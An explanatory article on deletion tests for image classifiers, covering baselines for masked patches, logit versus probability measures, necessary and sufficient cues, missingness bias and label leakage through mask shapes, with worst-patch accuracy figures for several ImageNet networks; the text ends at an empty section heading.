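# Removing One Feature or Many: What Deletion Tests Show About What an Image Classifier Relies On

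## What is deleted, and how is the effect measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label for what the picture shows. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. They have millions of parameters, and nobody can simply read off from these which parts of a picture led to a given label. Deletion tests investigate this without inspecting the parameters. A researcher hides part of the picture, runs the classifier again and compares the two outputs. If the output barely changes, the classifier may not have used the hidden part, or something else in the picture may have compensated for its absence. A single comparison is not enough to determine which.

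A classifier that has to choose between "waterbird" and "landbird" computes a raw score for each label, called the logit, which can be any number. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of these powers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If a photograph of a duck on a lake gets a logit of 4 for "waterbird" and 1 for "landbird", the softmax gives "waterbird" a probability of about 0.95. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability.

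A grid of four rows and four columns divides the photograph into 16 patches, which are square blocks of neighbouring pixels. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, each patch holds 3,136 pixels. The duck might fill five patches and the lake the other eleven. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) uses 16 patches in this way on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The unit that a test removes is called a "feature". Here a feature is a patch, but it can also be a pixel, an object part such as a wing, or a whole cue such as the background.

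Most networks accept only complete images, so a deleted patch has to be filled with something, called the baseline. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, reviewed 26 explanation methods that work by removal and found many baselines, including zeros, a fixed grey, a blurred copy of the original, and new content from a generative model. They argue that blur does not fully remove anything, because the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones, and a large smooth object such as a mountain survives it. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, point out that a flat colour can also be a problem, since a green filling may count as evidence for grass and so raise the score of animals that often stand on it. Some of any measured effect can therefore come from the filling rather than from the loss of the patch.

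### The drop, for one feature and for several

Write x for the image, f(x) for the classifier's output for one class of interest, and S for the set of features to remove. The drop is

D(S) = f(x) − f(x without S)

where "x without S" is the same image with the baseline in place of every feature in S. (Much of the literature uses S for the features that stay, so the formulas there look reversed.)

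If the duck's head is in patch 6 and its breast in patch 7, then D({6}) is the drop from a single deletion. The tester puts patch 6 back before deleting patch 7. D({6, 7}) is the drop from a group deletion, in which both patches are removed at once. D({6, 7}) may not equal D({6}) + D({7}), and the difference between the two is the joint excess. The drop is negative when the removed patch held evidence against the class. A grid of 16 patches allows 16 single deletions, 120 pairs and 65,535 groups of any size, including single patches, so testing every group soon takes too much computation.

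Testing features one at a time is older than the current generation of image classifiers. In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed explaining a prediction by comparing the probability of a class when all features are known with its probability when one feature is unknown. They approximated "unknown" by averaging over the values that feature takes elsewhere in the data. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied a cruder version to photographs. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the output at every position to find out whether the network had located the object or was just using its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball".

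Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, combined these two lines of work. They expected a network to be robust to losing one pixel, so they removed small squares of connected pixels, usually 10 by 10, and filled them with samples that fitted the surrounding image. They were surprised to find that even one missing pixel had some effect. They described removing a square as removing several features at once, whereas Hesse and colleagues remove a far larger square and call it a single deletion.

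Whether a deletion counts as "single" or "group" depends on the unit. Blanking out the lake, which covers eleven patches, is a single deletion if the features are "bird" and "background", but a group deletion if they are patches. Deleting one patch is also a group deletion if the features are pixels. A claim that a classifier withstands single deletions therefore means very little unless the unit is known. The shape of the unit also matters. Grid cells are laid out without regard to the picture's contents, so one cell can hold half a wing and some water. *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual alternative, superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar neighbouring pixels. Superpixels follow the contents of the image better, but deleting the duck along its outline leaves its shape visible.

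### Logit, probability or label

So far f has been "the output". Three common measures of the effect are the change in the logit, the change in the probability, and whether the predicted label changes. They can give very different results. The numbers below are made up for the duck photograph, with a different patch removed in each row.

| Removed | Logit, waterbird | Logit, landbird | Probability, waterbird | Label |
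|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 1 | 0.95 | waterbird |
| patch A | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | waterbird |
| patch B | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | waterbird |
| patch C | 4 | 3 | 0.73 | waterbird |
| patch D | 2 | 2.5 | 0.38 | landbird |

Patch B supported both labels equally, so removing it lowers the "waterbird" logit by a full point but leaves the probability unchanged. Removing patch C leaves the "waterbird" logit unchanged but raises the rival's, so the probability of "waterbird" falls. Zintgraf and colleagues give this as the reason to look at scores both before and after the softmax. For their elephant picture, the three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant, and the maps of supporting evidence looked similar when drawn from the logits. The maps drawn from the probabilities differed, and showed that the ears decided between the three classes.

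The label is the least sensitive of these measures, and only deleting patch D changes it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use the drop in the logit because a cue can influence a decision substantially without being able to overturn it. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, start from the label and add the classifier's confidence as a further condition. The label has the practical advantage of meaning the same thing for every network. A logit drop of 1 may be large in one network and trivial in another, so Hesse and colleagues, who want to compare networks, use only the order of the drops across the patches of an image.

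### Which parts to remove

A tester can remove every patch in turn, but there are usually too many possible groups of patches to test them all, so the tester has to choose which groups to remove. Even with single patches, the tester has to decide whether to report the average effect or the effect of removing the most damaging patch.

The simplest policy is to remove patches at random. LIME and RISE, two popular methods for producing heatmaps (maps that score each part of an image by importance), do this. According to Gaya-Morey and colleagues, both keep or remove each region with equal probability, so about half the image is missing in any one trial. Another policy is to remove patches in the order a heatmap ranks them, starting with the highest score and leaving earlier patches out, and to record the output at each step. The result then depends on the heatmap as much as on the classifier.

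The third policy is to search each image for its worst case. Hesse and colleagues do this for single patches when they measure accuracy on damaged images, deleting the patch from each photograph whose removal does the most harm. The result can be very different from that of deleting a random patch. If a classifier depends entirely on the duck's head, and the head sits in one of 16 patches, then 15 of the 16 possible deletions do no harm and the other makes the classifier fail. An average over random deletions would make that classifier look robust. The search takes only 16 runs per image for single patches, but there are 12,870 ways to remove eight patches out of 16, so the "worst case" for large groups is usually only the worst of the combinations tried.

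### Deleting, swapping and retraining

People describe three different experiments as removing the lake. The first is deletion in the sense used so far, where the trained network stays unchanged and is tested on the duck against a grey or otherwise uninformative background.

In a cue swap, the tester replaces the lake with a forest. This both removes evidence for "waterbird" and adds evidence for "landbird", so the effect can be much larger than that of deletion, and a classifier that is still correct on the grey background may fail on the forest. The standard dataset for such tests is Waterbirds, which contains composite pictures in which the type of bird usually goes with a land or water background. Wang and Lu use it together with UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object in the scene act as shortcuts. For their comparison images, they keep the foreground fixed and either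 remove the shortcut or sample a new one independently. The second option produces a mixture of cases, since the new background may conflict with the bird or match it.

The third experiment is to train a new network on pictures that never had the lake. Covert and colleagues include methods of this type in their survey, but they observe that the predictions no longer come from the original model. This is a serious limit if the original model is the one being studied. Suppose the original network used only the water and ignored the bird. A new network trained without water would have to learn feathers and beaks, and might be just as accurate. Its accuracy would show that the task can be learned without the lake, but not what the original network was doing.

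### Core, spurious and redundant cues

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) defines a core cue as a visual pattern that is part of the class object, like fur for an otter, and a spurious cue as one that the class does not require and that can appear with other classes. For the duck, the bill is core and the lake is spurious. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) makes the same distinction, with limbs as a core cue for "dog", and adds that even its more formal version of the definition is incomplete.

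These definitions concern how a cue relates to the label, not whether a particular network uses it. A lake is therefore a spurious cue for "waterbird" even if the network ignores it. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses "spurious" more narrowly, only for correlated features that a classifier has picked up.

A cue is redundant when other cues in the same image compensate for its loss, so redundancy depends on both the image and the network. The bill may be redundant while the feet are visible, but not once reeds cover them. A cue can be both spurious and redundant. If the network has learned to use both water and the shape of a duck, either may be enough for it to predict "waterbird". Deleting the lake will then change little, even though the network can use water as a shortcut.

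### Two meanings of "relies on"

That last case shows that relying on a cue can mean two things. The cue may be necessary, so that the output would change without it, or sufficient, so that the cue alone would produce the output. Dabkowski and Gal define an image region for each meaning: the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification, and the smallest region that allows one by itself. In their photograph of seals, the sufficient region showed little more than part of one face with whiskers, and the classifier was still over 90% confident. The region they had to remove to prevent a confident classification was much larger.

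In the notation above, necessity is measured by D(S), and sufficiency by the drop from removing everything except S, which should be close to zero. Researchers differ in how strictly they define necessity. Wang and Lu count a cue as evidence once D(S) passes a threshold. Kelly and Chockler require the label to change. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) is stricter still, requiring that the output without S fall to about the level it would have if the whole image were missing. Patch A in the table could pass the first test and fail the other two.

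The same paper explains that a set can be sufficient without being necessary when the rest of the image also contains important features. Bird feeders, an example from *Spurious Features Everywhere*, often appear in photographs of hummingbirds. That paper calls such a feature harmful if the feeder alone is enough to trigger "hummingbird" when there is no bird in the picture. The feeder is then sufficient, but deleting it from a photograph that does contain a hummingbird may have no visible effect, because the bird is still there. Conversely, a network might need both a duck shape and water to predict "waterbird", in which case each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

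Whether a set of pixels is sufficient for a label also depends on which other pixels are visible. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet50, a standard network, labels "ladybug". A small set of the photograph's pixels gets the same label when everything else is masked, but uncovering no more than 20 further pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt.

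## Why should a robust classifier barely react when one feature is removed?

Zintgraf and colleagues removed small squares because they expected that removing any one pixel would barely change a network's output. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and changing one almost never changes what the photograph shows. If the network's output is equally stable, deleting pixels one at a time reveals little about what the network uses, because nearly every pixel will score close to zero, including the pixels on the duck. Ideally, the researchers would have removed every possible subset of pixels, but an image of this size has 2^50,176 subsets, far too many to test.

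### Spread and concentrated evidence

How far this argument holds depends on where the evidence is in the image. The decision margin is the "waterbird" logit minus the "landbird" logit, and the network predicts "waterbird" when the margin is above zero. Suppose the margin is 4 and is the sum of the contributions from the 16 patches, though contributions rarely add up so neatly in a real network. The table shows three ways the patches could produce that margin.

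| | 16 patches give 0.25 each | 4 patches give 1 each | 1 patch gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin after the worst single deletion | 3.75 | 3 | 0 |
| Average drop over all 16 single deletions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fewest deletions that bring the margin to zero | 16 | 4 | 1 |

When the evidence is spread evenly across patches, removing one lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 0.982 to 0.977. When all the evidence is in one patch, removing that patch lowers the probability to 0.5, and the network no longer favours either label. The average drop is the same in every column, so the columns differ only in the worst case.

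A margin can also include evidence against the label. If one patch contributes 6 and the other fifteen contribute a total of −2, the margin is 4. Deleting the first patch lowers the margin to −2, and the label changes.

Ordinary training gives some reason to expect an even spread of weight across patches, because it often penalises the sum of the squared weights. If all 16 patches are equally informative, a linear classifier can reach a margin of 4 with sixteen weights of 0.25, whose squares add up to 1, or with a single weight of 4, whose square is 16. The penalty therefore favours the sixteen small weights. But patches are seldom equally informative, and if the head is by far the most reliable sign of a duck, most of the weight may still go to the head.

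### Prediction difference analysis, step by step

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, describe the published version of their method, which goes by the name of prediction difference analysis. It starts by asking what the classifier would predict if the contents of a square w were unknown:

p(c | x without w) = Σ p(w′ | rest of x) × p(c | x with w′ in place of w)

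The sum averages the classifier's probability for class c over every content w′ that the square could have had, weighting each by how likely it is given the rest of the picture. This is called "marginalising out" the square. A 10-by-10-pixel colour square has too many possible contents to try them all, so the method averages over ten samples.

The older method of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko ignored the rest of the picture when sampling pixel values, which could put a red pixel in the middle of a clear blue sky. Zintgraf and colleagues reasoned that a pixel depends mostly on nearby pixels and hardly at all on its position in the image. They place a 14 by 14 window around the 10 by 10 square, keep the 96 pixels of the rim fixed, and sample the 100 pixels inside to match. They sample from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve over many variables, which they fitted to about 25,000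 ImageNet patches in the first version of the work.

The next step compares the two predictions. The score is the "weight of evidence":

WE = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without w), where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p)

The score is measured in bits. Near certainty, the odds can change a lot while the probability hardly moves. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is only 0.009 in probability, but 3.3 bits of evidence. With two classes and a single filling, the score is the drop in the decision margin divided by the natural logarithm of 2, so each lost point of margin is about 1.44 bits. In a picture that one network correctly labelled "cockatoo", the bird's face scored positive and parts of its body scored negative. The second-highest class was "white wolf", and the body was probably evidence for it.

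Finally, the square moves across the image one pixel at a time. Away from the edges, each pixel falls inside 100 different squares, and its final score is the average of theirs, so the score describes the pixel's neighbourhood as much as the pixel itself. A 224 by 224 image has 46,225 positions for the square, and with ten samples at each, the classifier runs more than 460,000 times. The analysis took about 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and 70 for the larger VGG network.

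### Why predictable pixels score low

Suppose the square lies in the middle of a calm lake. The rim around it is blue-grey, so the samples are blue-grey too, and filling the square with one barely changes the image. The output therefore hardly changes, however much the classifier depends on water at that spot. A square gets a high score only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its surroundings.

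Zintgraf and colleagues regard this as an improvement and call the predictable pixels redundant. In their saxophone image, sampling without regard to neighbouring pixels gave too much importance to pixels that their neighbours easily predict. Conditional sampling concentrated the scores around the object.

This kind of redundancy is a property of the photograph, not of the network. A network might look only at one small square of the lake. Painting that square red could make it fail, yet conditional sampling would give the square a low score because it would keep filling the square with water. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) describes the same trade-off for tables of data. Replacement values that ignore the other features can produce unrealistic combinations and force the model to extrapolate. Values that fit the other features avoid this, but they change what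 the test measures.

### One missing pixel did have an effect

Zintgraf and colleagues observed that removing a single pixel had a surprising effect on AlexNet. The first version of their paper shows this on a photograph of an elephant. In their examples, the most relevant single pixels lay along the outlines of the objects.

They give no figure for the size of the effect, which could be very small. If a margin of 4 were spread evenly over 50,176 pixels, each pixel would contribute about 0.00008, and a heatmap scaled to its own largest value would still show it. So the result contradicts the expectation that one pixel has no effect at all, but it is compatible with the milder claim that a robust classifier reacts very little.

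The case for removing larger squares also still holds. When single pixels were removed, it was hard to interpret which ones counted for the class and which against it. Squares of 10 by 10 pixels gave clearer maps, but very large squares gave blurry ones. The maps for larger squares were also not just averages of the single-pixel maps, so removing neighbouring pixels together revealed something that removing each alone had not.

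### Training for the worst deletion

Ten years earlier, in *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) had approached the same idea through training. They wanted to avoid classifiers that put too much weight on one feature, since that feature may be missing later. A camera pixel can fail, and a word that identifies spam this month may not appear in next month's spam.

Their classifier is linear: it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, written w·x. With labels y of +1 and −1, the margin is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier of this type, uses the hinge loss [1 − y(w·x)]₊. This is zero once the margin reaches 1, and grows as the margin falls below that. Globerson and Roweis replace it with the worst value the loss can take when an adversary may set up to K features of the example to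 zero:

h(w; x, y) = max over deletions of K features of [1 − y(w·x after deletion)]₊

Training then minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σ h, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, Σ h is the sum of the losses over the training examples, and C sets how much the losses count relative to the penalty on the weights.

In a linear classifier, each feature makes its own contribution to the margin, so the worst deletion always removes the K largest contributions. Finding it doesn't require checking the huge number of ways to choose, for example, 50 pixels out of 784. The whole problem can therefore be rewritten as a quadratic program, which standard software can solve exactly. In the 16-patch example with K = 1, the evenly spread margin falls to 3.75, for a loss of zero, while the concentrated margin falls to 0, for a loss of 1. With the even spread, the loss stays at zero until K reaches 13.

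They compared this method with an ordinary SVM. On artificial data with 20 features, one of them much more informative than the rest, they deleted that feature from the test examples with increasing probability. The SVM's error rose, while the new method's stayed roughly constant. They then took twelve pairs of handwritten digits that an SVM found hard to tell apart, trained on 50 intact images per digit, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images. Both methods got worse, but the new one did so more slowly. The ordinary SVM also penalizes squared weights, so that penalty alone protected less than training for the worst case did.

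Globerson and Roweis chose K using held-out images with the same number of deleted pixels as the test images, so the method was partly tuned in advance to the damage. In a later experiment, for a chapter in *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008), they worked with Teo and Smola and deleted nothing. They trained on 4,000 emails from one inbox and tested on 7,500 from three others. The new method classified 86.63% correctly, against 77.20% for the SVM, so protection against deletion also helped with an ordinary change in the data. They acknowledge that the adversary can be too strong a model, and that accuracy may suffer when no features go missing or when there is plenty of training data.

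All of these classifiers are linear, and the training sets are small. The experiments show that classifiers can be trained to be robust to deletion and that this sometimes helps, but not that a deep network is robust without such training.

### When a good classifier has to react

Globerson and Roweis show three digits from which their adversary has deleted the 50 most damaging pixels. A five now looks like a three, an eight like a five, and a nine like a seven. A classifier that still labeled the altered nine a "nine" would also have to give that label to a real seven that looked the same. Robustness to deletion therefore becomes an error past a certain point, and a classifier should withstand only fewer deletions than it takes to turn one class into another.

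Some pairs of classes can be told apart by only one object part. Zintgraf and colleagues analysed a picture of a hot-air balloon and found that the VGG network gave the basket far more importance than any other part. The network's second choice was "parachute", and they presume it had learned to use the square basket to tell the two apart. If someone deletes the basket, a good classifier's confidence in "balloon" should fall. There would be much less reason for it to fall if the alternatives were all dogs and ducks. Whether a large drop from a single deletion is a fault therefore depends on which other labels the classifier has to rule out.

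Too strong a preference for insensitive rules can also keep a model from learning the true rule. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on simple logical rules with noisy input features. The best rule for predicting from noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true rule. Transformers are already biased towards low sensitivity, so they tend to learn the less sensitive rule instead.

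### Low sensitivity on average

Researchers often summarise how strongly a model reacts to single changes in one number, the average sensitivity. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, give the standard definition for a function f whose inputs are all +1 or −1. The influence of input i is

Inf_i(f) = E[ ((f(x) − f(x with input i flipped)) / 2)² ]

where E is the average over all possible inputs. If the output is also +1 or −1, the influence is the share of cases in which flipping input i changes the output. The average sensitivity is the sum of the influences. Flipping an input is closer to a cue swap than to a deletion, but averaging causes the same trouble for both.

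A function that copies its first input and ignores the other fourteen has an average sensitivity of 1. In a majority vote of fifteen inputs, each vote matters only if the other fourteen are tied, which happens about 21% of the time, so the average sensitivity is fifteen times that, or about 3.1. By this measure, the function that depends entirely on one input is less sensitive than the majority vote.

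A function that outputs +1 only if all fifteen inputs are +1 has a far lower average sensitivity still, below 0.001, because flipping one input of a random x almost never changes the output. But when all fifteen inputs are +1, flipping any one of them changes the output. A classifier like this would look extremely robust on average, but any single feature change would flip its label on the images it had labelled positive.

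A theorem by Friedgut shows that the link to concentration is general. A function with low average sensitivity agrees almost everywhere with one that uses only a few inputs. Haris and colleagues found strong concentration in three language models, using a related measure based on derivatives. In texts of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), only five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half of it. Image classifiers may well behave differently, but having many inputs does not guarantee that a network relies on many of them. Haris and colleagues propose adding noise to all inputs at once instead of changing them one by one.

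### Three explanations of a small drop

Zintgraf and colleagues argue that a good network tolerates the loss of any one pixel. If so, removing even an important pixel should change the prediction only slightly. This makes it hard to accept their claim that a small prediction difference indicates that the feature was not important for the decision.

There are three possible explanations when removing one feature barely lowers a classifier's output. The classifier may not use the feature. It may use the feature, but other features in the image back it up. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates this with the expression "1 OR 1", which stays 1 when either value is hidden, so hiding them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. Or the output may be saturated, meaning that it is so close to its ceiling that a real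 loss of evidence hardly shows. With two classes, a fall in the margin from 10 to 8 lowers the probability by only about 0.0003.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, also use the word "saturation" for backup. They deleted the head of a zebra from a photograph, and the confidence of five networks hardly changed. To test whether the softmax was responsible, they repeated the analysis with logits. The problem remained in some networks, and they name Inception V3 and ResNet as examples. The ceiling on probabilities can't fully explain the result in those networks. Either they relied on the rest of the zebra once the head was gone, or they had relied little on the head to begin with.

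A feature that is not used in one image may be used in another. Oh calls a feature "gated" when an unmet condition elsewhere switches its effect off. For example, a network might count webbed feet as evidence only when there is water in the picture. Deleting the feet of a duck standing on a lawn would then have no effect, even though no other feature was compensating for their loss. To distinguish gated features from redundant ones, Oh measures what a feature does by itself, what it does in context, and what the remaining features do without it. In tests on artificial data, this method identified the two cases with about 75% accuracy, while a score for how strongly features interact could not distinguish them.

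The same ambiguity affects deletions inside a network. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a second network to split an aircraft classifier's internal activity into separate components. Suppressing these one at a time changed no predictions. Blurring regions of the image had a larger effect, and the paper concludes that the evidence is distributed over many components and locations. That is plausible, but the predictions would also have stayed the same if the classifier did not need the suppressed components, or if the predicted class led by a large enough margin to survive the loss of one.

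## How much do real classifiers react to losing one patch?

Hesse and colleagues ran their worst-case search on the ImageNet evaluation photographs. A photograph counts as correct only if the network gives the right label no matter which of the 16 patches is missing. They ran the search before and after fine-tuning, which was extra training in which half the photographs had a missing patch. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the loss in percentage points.

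| Network | Intact | Worst patch deleted | Loss | Intact, fine-tuned | Worst patch deleted, fine-tuned | Loss, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | 36.4 | 35 | 72.1 | 46.3 | 26 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.9 | 34 | 76.9 | 54.0 | 23 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 46.9 | 31 | 78.8 | 57.5 | 21 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4 | 57.9 | 24 | 82.7 | 64.6 | 18 |
| BagNet-33 | 64.2 | 47.4 | 17 | 68.4 | 55.2 | 13 |

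VGG-16 and the two ResNets are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and can pass information between any two of them. BagNet-33 scores many regions, each 33 pixels wide, and averages the scores.

In the worst case, these classifiers don't meet the ideal of barely reacting to a single deletion. About 45% of the photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly contained at least one patch whose deletion made the label wrong. For ViT-B/16, the figure was about 29%.

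Deleting a typical patch may do much less harm. If each of those vulnerable photographs had exactly one harmful patch, deleting a patch at random would make ResNet-50 misclassify fewer than 3% of the photographs it had classified correctly. The real figure is higher if many photographs have several harmful patches, but worst-patch accuracy doesn't measure how many each photograph has.

The patches are also large, at 56 by 56 pixels. A distant duck on a lake could fit inside one, and a classifier that still predicted "duck" after losing that patch would have to be relying on the lake. Hesse and colleagues do not break down their results by object size, so readers cannot tell from the table how many of the errors were reasonable. ImageNet also has many classes that differ only in details, such as its dog breeds. If the deleted patch contained the muzzle, the network may predict a similar breed,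 which counts as a full error.

BagNet-33 is 12 points less accurate than ResNet-50 on intact photographs but 5 points more accurate when the worst patch is missing, probably because of its design. A missing patch affects only the regions that overlap it, roughly a fifth of them if the patch is away from the border, and the rest contribute to the average as before. This is close to the simple case in which each patch adds its own share to the margin. B-cos ResNet-50, a network built to be easier to explain, classifies 75.9% of intact photographs correctly, almost as many as the ordinary ResNet-50, but only 34.1% when the worst patch is missing. Accuracy on intact images is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a network loses when a patch is missing.

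All of these designs are several years old. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) uses three of them, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, with the same grid of 16 patches, but it compares heatmaps rather than counting errors. *CODI* (2026) introduces a newer vision transformer, trained without labels, and tests it by hiding many patches at once. Within the ResNet family, the worst-patch loss shrinks with depth, from 39 points for ResNet-18 to 31 for ResNet-152. Current networks may well lose even less, but B-cos is a reason to test this rather than assume it.

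### The hole as a new kind of input

Some of these errors may come from the filling rather than the lost information. Ordinary photographs rarely contain flat squares, so a photograph with a filled patch is out-of-domain, meaning unlike the images in the training data.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* how badly such inputs can mislead a network. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into much smaller patches, 196 per photograph and each 16 by 16 pixels, and blacked out more and more of them. With half the patches gone, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they removed. They call this shift missingness bias. Predictions changed quickly even when they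 removed the least relevant patches first, which is hard to explain by the loss of information.

Vision transformers can process an image with parts missing, so nothing has to fill the deleted area. They turn each small square of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position, and they can process any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues left out the tokens of the deleted squares. A small transformer, ViT-S, then mostly kept its predictions or changed to a label that made sense for what was left. When they blacked out the pixels instead, ViT-S did worse but still much better than ResNet-50, which suggests that both the deletion method and the type of network affect the result.

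These tests removed dozens of scattered patches, and the resulting black squares look like a crossword in a way that a single large square doesn't. Jain and colleagues also tried larger patches, up to 56 by 56 pixels, the size Hesse and colleagues used. ResNet-50's bias was smaller for very large patches, but it did not go away. So some of the 34 points that ResNet-50 loses are probably due to the hole, but the crossword examples exaggerate how many.

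The drift can also affect predictions about objects that weren't removed. Jain and colleagues trained networks to list all the objects in a photograph, then removed the people from 21,634 photographs and compared the lists of other objects before and after. ResNet-50's lists changed more when people were blacked out than ViT-S's lists did when the tokens showing people were dropped. The blacked-out areas may have caused the difference, but ResNet-50 may also have used people as a clue to other objects, such as tennis rackets.

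Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the usual formula for the size of the bias. Let q be the shares of the predictions that go to each class on intact images, and p the shares after random deletion. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

bias = Σ p(c) × ln( p(c) / q(c) )

Suppose a classifier for brain scans labels half of the intact scans "tumor" and half "healthy", and after deletion it labels 20% "tumor" and 80% "healthy". The bias is 0.2 × ln(0.4) + 0.8 × ln(1.6), or about 0.19. If the shares had stayed at 50% each, the bias would be zero, even if every label had switched. The formula therefore measures drift towards some classes but not errors that cancel out.

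In one of their examples, a vision transformer correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor". Masking irrelevant regions changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Because of the artefact, a deletion test would make the network appear to rely on those regions when it may not.

### What the filling adds

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, divide the effect of a deletion into three parts: the lost content, the colour that replaces it, and the shape of the hole. To see how much the last two matter, they deleted small patches from ImageNet photographs in different orders until nothing was left, and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy along the way. If only the lost content mattered, average accuracy should have been lower when the most important patches went first than when the order was random. With a grey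 filling, it was higher, at 0.37 compared with 0.24. It was lower, at 0.48 compared with 0.58, once they used layer masking, which keeps the filling out of the network's calculations.

The colour of the mask alone can decide the label. ResNet-50 often labelled a prairie grouse masked in black as a "black grouse", and it labelled a masked bee-eater as a kite or a vulture. Grey masks worked better than black ones overall. In medical images, a blank area can itself be the symptom. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where low values indicate that the normal muscle contractions are absent. Filling part of such a recording with zeros doesn't remove the evidence of disease and may add some.

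Other fillings also have problems. Jain and colleagues tried the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and ResNet-50 drifted in much the same way as with black. Blurring reduced the drift, but the researchers could still roughly recognise fully blurred photographs. A generative model can produce a natural-looking filling, but Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that it may paint a dog's missing snout back in. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) therefore reports deletion results for both zeros and blur, since a result that holds for both is more convincing than one that holds for either alone.

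Hesse and colleagues fill the patch with zeros after normalisation, a standard step that subtracts the dataset's average colour from every pixel. This makes the patch roughly mid-grey, which is gentler than black but still one of the fillings that caused ResNet-50 to drift.

### When the shape of the hole gives away the label

A hole that follows an object's outline, such as a black hole in the shape of sunglasses, can also help the classifier. To test this, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which kept the hole's area and colour but removed the object's outline. They compared ResNet-50's accuracy under the original and rearranged masks for several masking methods. For classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks, black and grey object-shaped holes lowered accuracy much less than layer masking did. A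 tester who saw only the small loss might conclude that the network recognises sunglasses by the face around them.

Further training on images with grey holes helps only partly. A ResNet-50 trained on many images with grey rectangles was far more robust to grey masks in general, but Balasubramanian and Feizi found that it still used the mask's outline to predict classes such as sunglasses and megaliths.

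Holes can leak the label even when they don't follow an outline. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a network has to classify images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so deleting the marked pixels leaves a hole on the left of every "left" image and on the right of every "right" image. A network retrained on these images can predict the label from the position of the hole.

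They then showed that this happens with real photographs. They used heatmaps to choose which pixels to delete from the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels the heatmap selected. For one type of heatmap, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures and 10% for guessing.

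Rong and colleagues express the problem in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the image after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information the filled image contains about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The tester wants only I(C; x′ | M), the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known. I(C; M) is the information in the mask alone. The final term can cancel I(C; M), but it becomes zero when the image shows exactly which pixels were filled, as it does with a flat filling. A small network trained to spot filled pixels made almost no mistakes when the filling was a fixed colour.

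Their remedy is to fill the missing pixels in a way that is harder to spot. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, plus a little noise. If the neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. Hesse and colleagues instead place their patches on a fixed grid and choose which to delete at random, so M does not depend on C and I(C; M) is zero. The mask then carries no information about C even if the holes are visible. This is also a reason to accept a fixed grid, even when its cells cut a duck's wing in half.

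### Fine-tuning with one missing patch

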